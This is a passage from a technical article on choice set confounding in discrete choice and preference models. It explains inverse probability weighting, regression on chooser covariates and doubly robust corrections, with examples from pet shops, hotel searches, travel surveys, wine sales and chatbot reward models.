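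Counting the orders gives the true shares. Out of 1,000 users, 50 chose Aki from the short list and 450 chose it from the long one, so 500 users prefer Aki to the pizzeria. If everyone saw the short list, Aki's share would be 50%. If everyone saw the long list, it would be between 45% and 50%, because the 50 users who chose Aki from the short list might have preferred Chiyo. The calculation requires the number of people who were offered each set, which most choice datasets record but analysts usually ignore.

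These limits assume that nobody's ranking changes with the option set, so they give the population's tastes if there is no decoy effect, but they cannot show that there is none. Wang also proves that data from several markets can determine the shares exactly. This requires tastes to differ enough between the markets and the same assignment rule to apply in all of them. The rule must also depend only on each person's predicted choice from a set.

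### Where the dependence comes from

Recommender systems deliberately make the options depend on the chooser, because they are designed to show people things they will like. This can distort preference weights as well as shares. Suppose half of a hotel site's visitors would pay more for a fourth star, and the site has learned to show them only four-star hotels. The other half do not care about stars and see both three-star and four-star hotels. Everyone dislikes high prices equally. In a logit model, a set of only four-star hotels has no effect on the estimated weight for stars. The estimate therefore comes entirely from the visitors who do not care about stars, and it is zero.

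Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in a large dataset of hotel searches on Expedia. Many users see hotels that already match what they want and then book the cheapest one, which makes price look more important than it would if they chose from a random list.

People also build their own option sets. When someone browses an online shop, the products they look at become the options, and their tastes guide what they look at. Tomlinson and colleagues consider this harder to correct than a recommender's influence. An analyst may be able to get the same information about users that a recommender had, but a person's age and gender are unlikely to explain how they browse.

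Researchers can also introduce the dependence themselves when they fill in option sets by rule, as they did for the San Francisco travel surveys. Koppelman and Bhat (2006), in *Self Instructing Course in Mode Choice Modeling*, give the full rules for 5,029 trips to work from the 1990 survey. There were six ways to travel. The two kinds of car sharing counted as options for everyone, and the rules for the other four used facts about the respondent:

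| Way to travel | Counted as an option if | Share of trips with this option | Share of trips made this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | The person had a licence and the household had a vehicle | 94.6% | 72.3% |
| Sharing a car, 2 people | Always | 100% | 10.3% |
| Sharing a car, 3 or more | Always | 100% | 3.2% |
| Public transport | It served the zones where the person lived and worked | 79.6% | 9.9% |
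| Cycling | Work was less than 12 miles away | 34.6% | 1.0% |
| Walking | Work was less than 4 miles away | 29.4% | 3.3% |

The two distance limits came from the longest trips that cyclists and walkers in the data had made, so the observed choices helped define the option sets.

Even if every rule is accurate, the sets of options still depend on the chooser. A person who hates driving is less likely to own a car, and a person who enjoys walking may look for a home near work. If people without cars choose between the bus and walking at different odds from people with cars, the difference may come from their preferences rather than from the lack of a car. Researchers have often used the San Francisco data to demonstrate context effects and to test new models of them. When Tomlinson and colleagues added facts about the respondents to the model, the apparent context effects were no longer statistically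 significant.

Economists often include facts about the chooser in their models to learn how income or age affects choices. Tomlinson and colleagues note that this can reduce confounding by accident, which may be why few people had recognised the problem.

Conversations with chatbots have the same structure. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that developers often collect comparisons from users who write their own prompts and then judge the answers. A medical expert is more likely than other users to ask about a niche topic, get two answers full of jargon, and prefer the more technical one. A reward model trained on these comparisons may learn that people in general like jargon in medical answers, even though mostly experts judged such answers.

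### Why good predictions hide the bias

Analysts usually check a model by setting aside some of the choices and testing how well the model predicts them. These choices come from the same people and the same way of assigning options as the rest of the data, so they contain the same confounding.

In the pet example, a model with a fish effect predicts that 50% of people will pick a dog when no fish is offered and 70% will when one is. Both predictions are right for new data of the same kind. A model without a fish effect predicts 62.5% for both sets and does worse on the test, even though it describes the population correctly. The model with the fish effect is better for a shop that only wants to forecast next month's sales under the same policy, because whether a fish is offered is a clue to who the customer is.

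The error matters when someone uses the model to decide how to change the options. An animal shelter that attributes the pattern in its data to the fish might offer every visitor a fish, expecting 70% of them to pick a dog instead of 50%. The share would be 62.5% either way. In the hotel example, the model with no weight on stars predicts existing bookings as well as a model with the correct weights would, because nobody who cares about stars is shown hotels with different star ratings. If the site began to show everyone a mixture of ratings, the predictions would be wrong for half of its visitors.

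Tomlinson and colleagues measured this in a simulation with 20 items, where they could set the strength of the confounding. A quarter of the option sets were random. In the rest, each item's chance of inclusion depended on how well it suited the chooser. Each trial had 10,000 choices. They trained several models on part of the confounded data, then tested them on other confounded data and on choices from random sets. As the confounding grew stronger, a plain logit model and a context-effect model without information about choosers predicted confounded choices better and choices from random sets worse. Researchers have often tested newer context-effect models on data that may be confounded, so some of those models' gains in accuracy may not reflect real context effects.

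Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found the same contrast in reward models for chatbots. They used a public dataset with two parts. In one part, people asked for assistance and judged which answer was more helpful. In the other, people tried to provoke harmful answers and judged which was more harmless. Other researchers had added synthetic labels that also score each pair by the other standard, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often a labeller's standard matched the type of prompt.

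When the labeller's standard always matched the type of prompt in training, the reward models did well on new matching examples. On mismatched examples, such as a harmful request judged for helpfulness, accuracy fell to just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were given each labeller's standard, but this was not enough because the training data had no examples of a labeller applying one standard to the other type of prompt. This violates positivity, the condition that every kind of chooser has some chance of being offered every option set under study. Accuracy on mismatched test examples rose as the share of mismatched examples in the training data increased.

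## Reweighting choices by the probability of the option set

An analyst who knows what determined each person's option set can correct for it by counting some choices more than others. In the pet shop, few cat people see a fish, but those who do can stand in for the cat people who don't. Medical researchers call this method inverse probability weighting (IPW) and use it to compare patients who received different treatments for reasons other than chance. Tomlinson and colleagues adapted it to discrete choice by treating the option set as the treatment. The procedure has four steps:

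1. Estimate the propensity $\Pr(C \mid x_a)$, the probability that a chooser with covariates $x_a$ faces option set $C$. The analyst needs covariates because most datasets have only one choice per person, which is too little to learn an individual's propensities.
2. Give each choice the weight $1/(N \Pr(C \mid x_a))$, where $N$ is the number of different option sets in the data.
3. Fit the choice model by maximising the weighted log-likelihood

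$$\ell_w(\theta) = \sum_{(a,C,i)} \frac{\log \Pr_\theta(i \mid C)}{N\,\Pr(C \mid x_a)}.$$

4. Use the fitted model to predict what the population would choose from other option sets.

The factor $N$ does not affect the fit. It only makes the weights average one.

There are two option sets in the pet shop, and each person has a propensity of 3/4 for one and 1/4 for the other. A choice from the likelier set gets a weight of $1/(2 \times 3/4) = 2/3$, and a choice from the less likely set gets a weight of $1/(2 \times 1/4) = 2$. The weights change the earlier table as follows:

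| Option set | Choosers | People | Weight | Weighted people | Weighted picks of a dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | Cat people | 300 | 2/3 | 200 | 50 |
| Cat, dog | Dog people | 300 | 2 | 600 | 450 |
| Cat, dog, fish | Cat people | 100 | 2 | 200 | 50 |
| Cat, dog, fish | Dog people | 900 | 2/3 | 600 | 450 |

Each option set now has 200 cat people and 600 dog people, the same mix as the population. Dogs win 500 of the 800 weighted choices (62.5%) in each set, so the apparent effect of the fish is gone.

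If the fish had really made dogs more attractive, the two weighted shares would still differ. IPW can therefore separate a real context effect from confounding. Wang's counting method cannot do this, because it assumes the fish changes nobody's ranking. For the pet data, the method gives the dog a share of 62.5% without the fish and between 44% and 62.5% with it.

The weighted fit describes the choices of the population as a whole, so its preference weights can differ from the average of individuals' weights. A 62.5% share gives log odds of 0.51 for a dog over a cat, whereas the average difference in value between a dog and a cat across individuals is 0.55.

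### Why the weights work

IPW needs two assumptions. One is positivity, which the chatbot comparisons violated: every kind of chooser needs some chance of facing every set. The other, which Tomlinson and colleagues call choice set ignorability, is that people with the same covariates have the same chances of facing each set:

$$\Pr(C \mid a, x_a) = \Pr(C \mid x_a).$$

Their Theorem 4 states that, under these assumptions, the weighted log-likelihood has the same expected value as the ordinary log-likelihood of an ideal dataset. That dataset has the same number of choices from the same population, but each person gets an option set at random, with every set equally likely.

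To see why, count how much a pick of $i$ from $C$ contributes in each dataset. Among $n$ observed choices, the expected number in which chooser $a$ faces $C$ and picks $i$ is $n \Pr(a)\Pr(C \mid a)\Pr(i \mid a, C)$. Multiplying by the weight gives

$$n \Pr(a)\,\Pr(C \mid a)\,\Pr(i \mid a, C) \times \frac{1}{N \Pr(C \mid x_a)} = \frac{n}{N}\,\Pr(a)\,\Pr(i \mid a, C).$$

The two propensities cancel because ignorability makes them equal. The right-hand side is the expected number of such picks in the ideal dataset, where each set has probability $1/N$. Positivity ensures that the analyst never divides by zero and that no kind of chooser is missing from any set.

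The theorem assumes the propensities are known. It also covers only the bias from how people got their option sets, so the analyst still needs a suitable choice model.

Ignorability is plausible when a recommender built the option sets and the analyst has all the information it used. Having only part of that information may not help much. Suppose the pet shop asks visitors about their last pet, and the answers correctly identify 80% of cat people and 80% of dog people. An analyst who weights by these answers gets a dog share of 54.5% without the fish and 68.7% with it, which only narrows the gap from 20 percentage points to 14. The analyst could not tell from the option sets, answers and picks that the remaining gap is false.

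Positivity is easier to check, and sometimes it obviously fails. In the San Francisco travel surveys, researchers filled in the option sets using facts that allow only one possible set for each respondent, so every propensity is one or zero. Weighting therefore cannot show how people without a car would choose if they had one.

*A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it a structural violation when some kinds of people could never have faced a particular option set. In a random violation, every kind of person could have faced each option set, but some combinations are rare or missing in the sample by chance. More data can fix a random violation but not a structural one.

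A website that controls its option sets can prevent structural violations by choosing some of the sets at random. If it draws a share $r$ of its sets uniformly from all $N$ possible sets, every propensity is at least $r/N$, so no correct weight exceeds $1/r$. For example, if 5% of the sets are drawn this way, no correct weight exceeds 20.

### An older use of weights

Economists had used a similar correction for a different problem. *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (Manski and Lerman, 1977) deals with surveys that recruit people through the option they chose. Interviewing train passengers at the station and drivers at the car park often costs less than visiting commuters at home, but the sample then has the wrong proportions of train passengers and drivers.

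Their remedy gives each person who chose option $i$ the weight $Q_i/H_i$, where $Q_i$ is the share of the population that chose that option and $H_i$ is the share of the sample that did. Suppose 10% of a city's commuters take the bus and the rest drive, and a planner interviews 500 bus riders and 500 drivers. Each bus rider gets a weight of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, and each driver gets $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. The method requires correct population shares, according to *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*, a guide to the statistics package choicer.

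Plain logit models often don't need this reweighting. Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden (2006), in *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples*, explain that if the model has a constant for each option, ignoring how the sample was drawn biases only the constants. In the bus survey, the constant for the bus would be too high by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, relative to the constant for the car, but the estimated weights on time and cost would still be right.

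This does not hold for many richer models, such as the nested logit, in which similar options share part of their random value. Bierlaire and colleagues simulated a Swiss population in which 13.4% of travellers took the ordinary train, then drew 100 samples in which 60% did. When they fitted a nested logit that ignored the sampling, most of the parameter estimates were significantly wrong.

Manski and Lerman's weights correct for who enters the sample and depend only on the option chosen. They would not fix the pet data, where the sample already has the right mix of people but different people saw different animals. They are easier to obtain than weights based on the option set, because a planner can look up how many people take the bus, while the probability that a particular person saw a particular list of hotels usually has to come from a model.

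### When a few choices count for many

Weighting makes estimates less precise because some people count for more than others. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}.$$

In the pet example, the weights sum to 1,600 and their squares sum to 2,133, so the effective sample size is 1,200. The weighted data are about as informative as 1,200 equally weighted choices, or 75% of the original number. *balance* (2023), which describes a Python package for weighting surveys, notes that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. The figure of 1,200 is therefore an approximation, because the weights here depend on whether someone is a cat person, which also affects what they pick.

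The loss grows quickly as the sorting gets stronger. Suppose 99% of dog people see the fish and 99% of cat people do not. Only 12 of the 1,200 dog people now choose without a fish, and each gets a weight of 50, so together they account for 600 of the 800 weighted choices from that option set. If one of them picks a cat instead of a dog, the dog's estimated share falls by 6 percentage points. The effective sample size for all 1,600 people is about 63.

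*Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis* (2026) recommends checking the effective sample size and the largest single weight as a share of the total. An analyst can also check whether the weighted mix of covariates is the same in every option set, as it is in the table above. These checks can reveal problems, but passing them does not show that the assumptions hold. For example, the analyst who used the visitors' last pets would have balanced the answers perfectly and still found a false fish effect.

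Standard confidence intervals may not reveal the problem either. They rely on a bell-curve approximation that needs many observations. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025) warn in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* that such methods can fail with no visible sign when the effective sample is small.

An analyst can cap extreme weights, which is called truncation. In the strongly sorted pet shop, capping the weights at 10 raises the effective sample size from 63 to about 460, but it also brings back much of the false effect. The dog's share is then 44% without the fish and 72% with it, compared with 26% and 75% without any weighting.

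Choosing how much to truncate takes some judgement. In simulations of medical-style comparisons, *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* found that light truncation never made estimates less efficient. Heavier truncation helped in many cases, but in some it gave IPW a bias that did not disappear as the sample grew.

Another response is trimming, which removes people with extreme propensities from the data, but it is harder to apply than a limit on the weights. Liu and colleagues generally consider cut-offs between 0.05 and 0.2 for comparisons of two treatments. In the strongly sorted pet shop, even a cut-off of 0.05 would remove everyone, since every visitor has a 99% chance of one set and a 1% chance of the other. Such cut-offs also make little sense when there are thousands of possible option sets, because nearly every propensity is tiny.

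When trimming does leave some people, the estimate applies only to them. If the shop also had undecided visitors who saw the fish half the time, trimming would keep those visitors and drop the cat people and dog people. The estimate could then be wrong for the population as a whole, even if it was accurate for the undecided visitors. This is a serious drawback in choice data, because choice set confounding arises only when people's tastes differ.

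Overlap weights avoid a sharp cut-off. For two option sets, they multiply each person's IPW weight by $e(1-e)$, where $e$ is the person's propensity for one of the sets. This gives the most influence to people who could easily have faced either set and almost none to those nearly certain to face one. The resulting weights are bounded, but the estimate again describes a different population.

Ma and colleagues suggest keeping the original question and measuring how much the answer depends on guesswork. They use the usual confidence interval for people with moderate propensities and a worst-case interval for the rest. The worst case assumes a limit on how sharply outcomes can change between similar people, and the analyst raises that limit until the conclusion no longer holds. For the pet shop, the analyst would work out how much the other visitors' tastes would have to differ from the undecided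 visitors' tastes to overturn the result.

### Propensities for a million option sets

With two option sets, an analyst can estimate the propensity with a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from covariates. With 20 items there are more than a million possible sets of two or more, and most never occur in a dataset of ordinary size. Tomlinson and colleagues describe estimating so many propensities as a difficult part of the method, and they used two shortcuts to do it.

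In their simulation, they ran one logistic regression per item to predict whether a chooser's set would include it, then multiplied the results. If $q_i(x_a)$ is the estimated chance that item $i$ appears, the propensity of a set is

$$\Pr(C \mid x_a) = \prod_{i \in C} q_i(x_a) \prod_{i \notin C} \big(1 - q_i(x_a)\big).$$

This replaces a million unknown propensities with 20 regressions. It assumes that, given the covariates, each item's presence is independent of the others'. A shop that stocks either all of a brand's products or none would violate this. Small errors can also compound when the factors are multiplied. If all 20 are 10% too high, the estimated propensity is 6.7 times its true value.

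For hotel searches on Expedia, where each search returns a list of hotels, they modelled the average features of the list. If $\bar{y}_C$ is the list's average price, star rating, review score, location score and promotion status, the model is

$$\bar{y}_C \sim \mathcal{N}(W x_a + z,\; \Sigma).$$

A least-squares regression gives $W$ and $z$, which determine how the expected averages depend on the covariates. The actual averages are normally distributed around the expected ones with covariance $\Sigma$, and the propensity is the density of this distribution at $\bar{y}_C$.

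This model cannot distinguish lists with the same averages. For example, a list of three-star hotels and a list with equal numbers of two-star and four-star hotels could get the same propensity, even though only the mixed list provides any evidence about how much people value stars. The bell curve also falls quickly away from its centre, so a list whose average price is four standard deviations from the expected price gets about 3,000 times the weight of an otherwise similar list at the expected price. If real prices have more outliers than a bell curve implies, a few unusual searches could dominate the estimate.

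Errors in the propensity model lead to errors in the final estimate. In a simulation study of two treatments, *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting* (Lee, Lessler and Stuart, 2011) found that wrongly specified logistic regressions increased both bias and standard errors. An analyst can avoid the propensity model by putting the covariates into the choice model, but then the choice model has to describe how tastes vary.

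### Simulated choices and hotel bookings

Tomlinson and colleagues tested IPW in their 20-item simulation, which they ran 16 times. They placed choosers and items at random on a circle, and choosers preferred items close to their own position. Each item also raised or lowered the values of the others by random amounts, so the data contained real context effects as well as confounding. The researchers scored each model by how high it ranked the option the chooser picked.

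IPW improved logit models' predictions for random option sets, both with and without information about the choosers. IPW also removed the false improvement from the context-effect model without information about choosers when confounding was stronger. But when confounding was weak, the weighted context-effect model did slightly worse, apparently because of the extra variance.

Conditions in the simulation favored IPW. The analysts knew the exact positions that determined the option sets, so ignorability held. Because a quarter of the sets were random, no correct weight could be much larger than 4. But the propensity model was not exactly right, because when random sets are mixed with tailored ones, whether one item appears is informative about whether another does. IPW was useful despite this error.

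The hotel data are more realistic, but the researchers could not check their predictions directly because they had no bookings from randomly assigned lists. As covariates they used details of each search, such as the number of adults and children. They thought these details would be better at explaining which hotels Expedia showed than which hotel a person liked. That favours IPW, although Expedia may also have used information that the dataset lacks.

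After weighting, all four models they tried penalized high prices much less. This fits their suspicion that Expedia's selection of hotels makes price look too important. The context effects involving price also shrank but did not disappear.

The log-likelihoods changed as well:

| Model | Without IPW | With IPW |
|---|---|---|
| Logit on hotel features | −839,499 | −786,653 |
| With information about choosers | −838,281 | −785,753 |
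| With context effects | −837,154 | −784,770 |
| With both | −835,986 | −783,928 |

Tomlinson and colleagues rescaled the weighted figures to estimate each model's log-likelihood if people had seen random lists. Weighting improved the plain logit's log-likelihood by 52,846, far more than any change of model did. They concluded that correcting for confounding makes the bookings much more consistent with utility maximisation, the theory behind all four models.

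This is weak evidence, because log-likelihoods can be used to compare two models only on the same data, and weighting changes the data. Some choices are easier to predict than others, and any weights that favour the easy ones will raise the log-likelihood. A pick between two equally good hotels contributes −0.69, while a pick among 20 equally good hotels contributes −3.00. Weights that favour short lists would raise the log-likelihood even if they had nothing to do with confounding.

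In the pet example, weighting removes the confounding but does not improve the log-likelihood. A plain logit scores −1,059 with or without the weights, because it predicts a dog share of 62.5% either way. A model with a fish effect drops from −1,027 to −1,059 when the weights are applied. The log-likelihood is useful for comparing models under the same weights. Adding the fish effect improves it by 32 without the weights and by nothing with them, which shows that the effect was false.

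IPW makes less difference in the same comparison on Expedia. Adding context effects to the plain logit improves the log-likelihood by 2,345 without IPW and by 1,883 with it, a drop of only about a fifth. The remaining improvement may reflect a real context effect or confounding that the covariates and the bell-curve model did not capture.

### Wines that nobody bought

In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) weighted pairs of options instead of whole option sets. They had 311,089 transactions by 23,721 customers of an online wine shop in Taiwan, but no record of which wines each customer had seen. They grouped the wines by region, grape and price. They recorded a customer as preferring one group to another if the customer bought from the first and not the second between 2021 and 2024.

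Popular wines appear in more of these comparisons than obscure ones. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues assumed that the chance of observing a comparison between wines $j$ and $k$ is $\pi_j \pi_k$, where $\pi_j$ is the chance that wine $j$ is observable. They estimated $\pi_j$ from the wine's features with a logistic model and weighted each comparison by $1/(\pi_j \pi_k)$. To save computing time, the fitting algorithm samples comparisons in proportion to their weights instead of going through the full list. A penalty on large parameters keeps the estimates from becoming too erratic.

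With ten recommendations per customer, the model predicted on average 9.1% of the new groups a customer would buy from, compared with 7.6% for a list of bestsellers. But Chen and colleagues compared the model only with the bestsellers and two simpler versions of itself, not with the same model without weights, so the gain may come entirely from personalisation.

The propensities also depend only on the wine, so the weights can correct for a site that shows Bordeaux to everyone more often than other wines. They can't correct for choice set confounding, which occurs when the site shows Bordeaux mainly to people who like it.

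A more basic problem is that a customer who never saw a wine did not reject it, but the data record it as losing to everything that customer bought. IPW can't fix this, because it changes how much each comparison counts, not which wine won. It may even make the problem worse, because obscure wines have low propensities, so their false losses get large weights.

The product formula does not fit this way of recording comparisons either. A pair enters the data when a customer buys exactly one of the two wines. If customers buy each wine independently, two wines with a 10% chance of purchase each produce a comparison for 18% of customers. A wine with a 10% chance and one with a 1% chance produce a comparison for 10.8%. To match both figures, the formula has to predict 6.5% for two wines with a 1% chance each. The true figure is 2%, so that pair would get less than a third of its proper weight.

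Chatbot developers face the same problem when they learn from what users do instead of asking them to compare answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that a user who copies an answer probably liked it, but a user who doesn't copy it may have liked it too. People often copy good factual answers but rarely copy friendly conversation. Their method estimates both the probability $p$ that the user liked an answer and the probability $t$ that the user would copy an answer they liked. An answer that nobody copied then counts as liked with probability

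$$\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}.$$

If $p$ is 60% and users copy only 20% of the answers they like, an uncopied answer still has a 55% chance of being liked. If they copy 90%, the chance falls to 13%.

Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if these estimated probabilities are correct. Copying data alone cannot guarantee that, because the data give only the rate at which users copy, which is the product $pt$. A copying rate of 12% could mean that users liked 60% of the answers and copied a fifth of those, or that they liked 15% and copied four-fifths. To tell these cases apart, a developer must make further assumptions about what drives liking and copying, or ask some users directly.

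## Controlling for who is choosing

An analyst who cannot model how people got their option sets may still be able to model how their tastes differ. Economists do this by adding covariates to the value function, so that the preference weights vary with the chooser. Tomlinson and colleagues showed that this corrects for choice set confounding in the same way that regression controls correct for confounding in other observational studies.

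### Weights that depend on covariates

There are two common versions. The multinomial logit gives each option its own response to the chooser's covariates $x_a$:

$$v_i(a) = \alpha_i + \gamma_i \cdot x_a.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the option's value to someone whose covariates are all zero, and $\gamma_i$ contains the amount that each covariate adds. The conditional multinomial logit works with the features of the options instead:

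$$v_i(a) = (\theta + B x_a) \cdot y_i.$$

The table of numbers $B$ has a row for each feature and a column for each covariate. (Many textbooks use "multinomial logit" for any logit model with more than two options.)

Suppose a hotel site records whether a trip is for business ($x = 1$) or leisure ($x = 0$). If the weight on price is $-0.02 + 0.01x$ per dollar and the weight on stars is $0.4 + 0.4x$, leisure travellers would pay $20 for an extra star and business travellers $80. The covariate can affect choices only by changing the weight on some feature, because a fixed amount added to every hotel's value would cancel out, as rain did for the commuters.

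With 1,000 hotels and 10 covariates, the multinomial logit has 11,000 parameters. The conditional version with five hotel features has 55 and can also predict choices of hotels that were not in the data.

The correction relies on an assumption that Tomlinson and colleagues call preference ignorability, which says that the covariates capture all the differences in preference between choosers:

$$\Pr(i \mid a, x_a, C) = \Pr(i \mid x_a, C).$$

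Their Theorem 6 states that if this holds and the choice model is correctly specified, maximum likelihood is consistent. As the data grow, the estimated $\Pr(i \mid x_a, C)$ converges to each chooser's true $\Pr(i \mid a, C)$.

The way people got their option sets does not matter here, because of how the likelihood splits up. The log probability of one observation is

$$\log \Pr(a) + \log \Pr(C \mid a) + \log \Pr_\theta(i \mid x_a, C).$$

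Only the last term contains the preference weights, so the analyst can estimate them by maximising that term without knowing the middle one. If the covariates omit some difference in taste between choosers, the last term is wrong, and the option set gives information about the omitted difference.

The pet shop example needs only one covariate, $x$, which is 1 for dog people and 0 for cat people. The log odds of choosing a dog over a cat are then $-1.10 + 2.20x$, regardless of which animals the shop shows each group, and a fish effect added to the model is estimated as zero. Weighted by group size, the model's predictions for the two groups average to the correct 62.5%.

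### What each correction has to observe

IPW requires covariates that explain the option set, while regression requires covariates that explain the preference. Tomlinson and colleagues consider regression's requirement harder to meet in practice. A recommender's owner can look up its limited list of inputs, but nobody has a list of everything that makes a person like a hotel. However, regression gives choice probabilities for individual choosers, whereas Tomlinson and colleagues' version of IPW gives them only for the population as a whole.

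Regression can also make predictions where positivity fails. Suppose the pet shop shows the fish to every dog person and to no cat person. IPW then has nothing to reweight, but a logit with the covariate still predicts that 75% of dog people would pick a dog if there were no fish. This prediction relies on the IIA assumption that their odds of picking a dog over a cat stay the same in the smaller set. If the analyst adds a fish effect to the model, the data determine only that this effect and the effect of being a dog person add up to 2.20. The San Francisco travel surveys have the same weakness.

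Neither method can fill every gap. On the hotel site where visitors who care about stars see only four-star hotels, a covariate that identified those visitors would not help, because their choices contain no evidence of how much they value stars.

Tomlinson and colleagues' two assumptions are each sufficient, but they can differ less than they appear to. The bias comes from facts about the chooser that affect both the options and the taste and are missing from the data. The analyst who knows only each visitor's last pet has this problem, because the last pet is an imperfect sign of taste. Among visitors who last had a dog, dogs win 65% of the time without a fish and 73.6% with one. Among those who last had a cat, dogs win 35% of the time without a fish and 59.6% with one. Averaged over the population, these figures give exactly the same false fish effect as IPW did.

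If the shop itself had used the last pet to decide who saw the fish, IPW would give 62.5% for both sets. Regression would too, even though the last pet does not fully describe anyone's taste, because among visitors with the same last pet, those who saw the fish would have the same mix of tastes as those who did not. Regression's predictions for individuals would still be wrong. It would give everyone who last had a dog a 71% chance of picking one, when the true chance is 75% for some and 25% for others. The average comes out right partly because people only ever pick two of the animals. With three popular animals, a mixture of cat people and dog people would not follow a logit.

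Having the right covariates is not enough if the rest of the model is wrong. In Tomlinson and colleagues' 20-item simulation, a multinomial logit given the choosers' exact positions still got worse at predicting choices from random option sets as confounding increased, because it had no terms for the context effects in the data. A model that included both the covariates and the context effects predicted well without any weighting.

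When Tomlinson and colleagues added the details of each Expedia search to the model as covariates, the improvement in log-likelihood from context effects fell only slightly, from 2,345 to 2,294. They thought that the context effects might be real, that the covariates might be inadequate, or both.

### Using both corrections

An analyst who trusts neither model completely can weight the choices and put covariates into the value function:

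$$\ell_{dr}(\theta) = \sum_{(a,C,i)} \frac{\log \Pr_\theta(i \mid x_a, C)}{N\,\Pr(C \mid x_a)}.$$

Statisticians call an estimator doubly robust if it needs only one of two models to be right. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that the two corrections do not interfere, so combining them preserves each method's guarantee under that method's conditions.

If the choice model is right, the slope of the log-likelihood at the true preference weights averages zero for every kind of chooser and every option set. Weighting by the wrong propensities leaves that average at zero, so the estimate stays consistent. If the choice model is wrong but the propensities are right, the weighted data still resemble choices from randomly assigned sets. The fit is then the closest that a model of that form can get to those choices, though it may still be poor.

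Adding IPW weights to a choice model increases the variance of its estimates. In the strongly sorted pet shop, where 99% of dog people see the fish, a correct choice model can use all 1,200 dog people equally to estimate how often they pick a dog, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. With the weights, their choices provide only as much information as about 48 equally weighted ones, and the standard error rises to 6.3 points. If the choice model was already correct, the analyst gains nothing from the weights. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest using only one of the methods when there is good reason to trust its assumption.

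*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies a different form of the same idea to chatbot training. It combines a model of which answer people prefer with weights based on how likely the original chatbot was to write each answer. Developers often have that chatbot and can calculate these probabilities, so they are much easier to get than the propensity of a hotel list. However, the weights correct only for which answers a prompt received, not for who wrote the prompt.

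### When users write the prompts

In chatbot data, the option set is a prompt together with two answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar frame the user's choice as a causal problem in which the prompt and answers are the treatment and the user's verdict is the outcome. The user's aims and expertise affect the verdict directly, and they also affect the prompt, which affects the answers. For example, a medical expert might ask technical questions and also prefer answers with jargon.

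Hardly any two users write the same prompt, so a reward model has to generalise from features that prompts and answers share. For text, positivity therefore requires overlap in those features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of limited overlap using UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers separately on qualities such as truthfulness and following instructions. They varied the correlation between two features in the training data. On test data where that relationship had shifted, accuracy was 64.5% when the training correlation was 0 and 57.8% when it was 0.9.

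This test does not depend on differences between users. If two good qualities nearly always occur together, we cannot tell from comparisons which of them people wanted. In an ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.9 between them multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by about 5.3.

Users' aims create the same problem between the user and the prompt. In the study of helpful and harmless answers described earlier, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model that all knew which objective the labeller was applying:

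- The base model takes the objective as one more input.
- The multihead model has a shared network that turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and then a separate output for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds a second network that tries to guess the objective from those numbers. Training adjusts the shared network to make the guess fail, by a technique called gradient reversal, so that the reward does not depend on hidden traces of who was asking.

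When objective and prompt type always coincided in training, accuracy on mismatched cases was 54.9% for the base model, 53.8% for the multihead model and 53.5% for the adversarial model. The adversarial model, the most elaborate correction, was the least accurate, though the differences are small.

A simple version of the value function shows why. Let $c$ be 1 if the labeller is judging harmlessness and 0 if helpfulness, and let $p$ be 1 for a prompt meant to provoke harm and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weights on an answer's features are $\theta + b\,c + d\,p$. If $c$ always equals $p$, the data determine $b + d$ but not $b$ or $d$ separately. To predict how a labeller would judge the helpfulness of answers to a harmful prompt, where $c = 0$ and $p = 1$, we need $d$ by itself.

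Separate outputs don't supply it, because the helpfulness output was never trained on harmful requests. The adversarial model may even lose useful information. When the objective always matches the type of prompt, hiding the objective also hides whether the request was harmful, which the model needs in order to judge harmlessness. Some mismatched examples in the training data would give the technique more evidence for separating the two. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has since applied gradient reversal to a different problem, reward models that favour long or flattering answers.

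Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, objected that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar had offered no concrete correction that would scale, and proposed one. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They assume that the data record every confounder $u$, and then average over its values:

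$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u \Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u)\,\Pr(u).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt. For the helpful and harmless data, $u$ is the objective. For a second dataset, built from Reddit votes, $u$ is the community where the discussion took place. The training procedure inserts different values of $u$ into each prompt and averages the loss over them.

The formula requires a judgement of each pair under every objective, but when each prompt comes with only one objective, the data don't include the others. The procedure supplies the missing judgements by reusing the original one. If a labeller judging harmlessness preferred an answer, the procedure also counts that answer as preferred when the prompt carries the helpfulness tag. This teaches the model to ignore the tag without finding out which answer a labeller judging helpfulness would have preferred.

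Across three small language models, accuracy was 3 to 6 points higher than with DPO on the Reddit data and 1 to 3 points higher on the helpful and harmless data. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each was measured on 256 pairs and has a standard error of about 3 points. The test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs and have the same confounding, so higher accuracy on them is not evidence that the confounding is gone.

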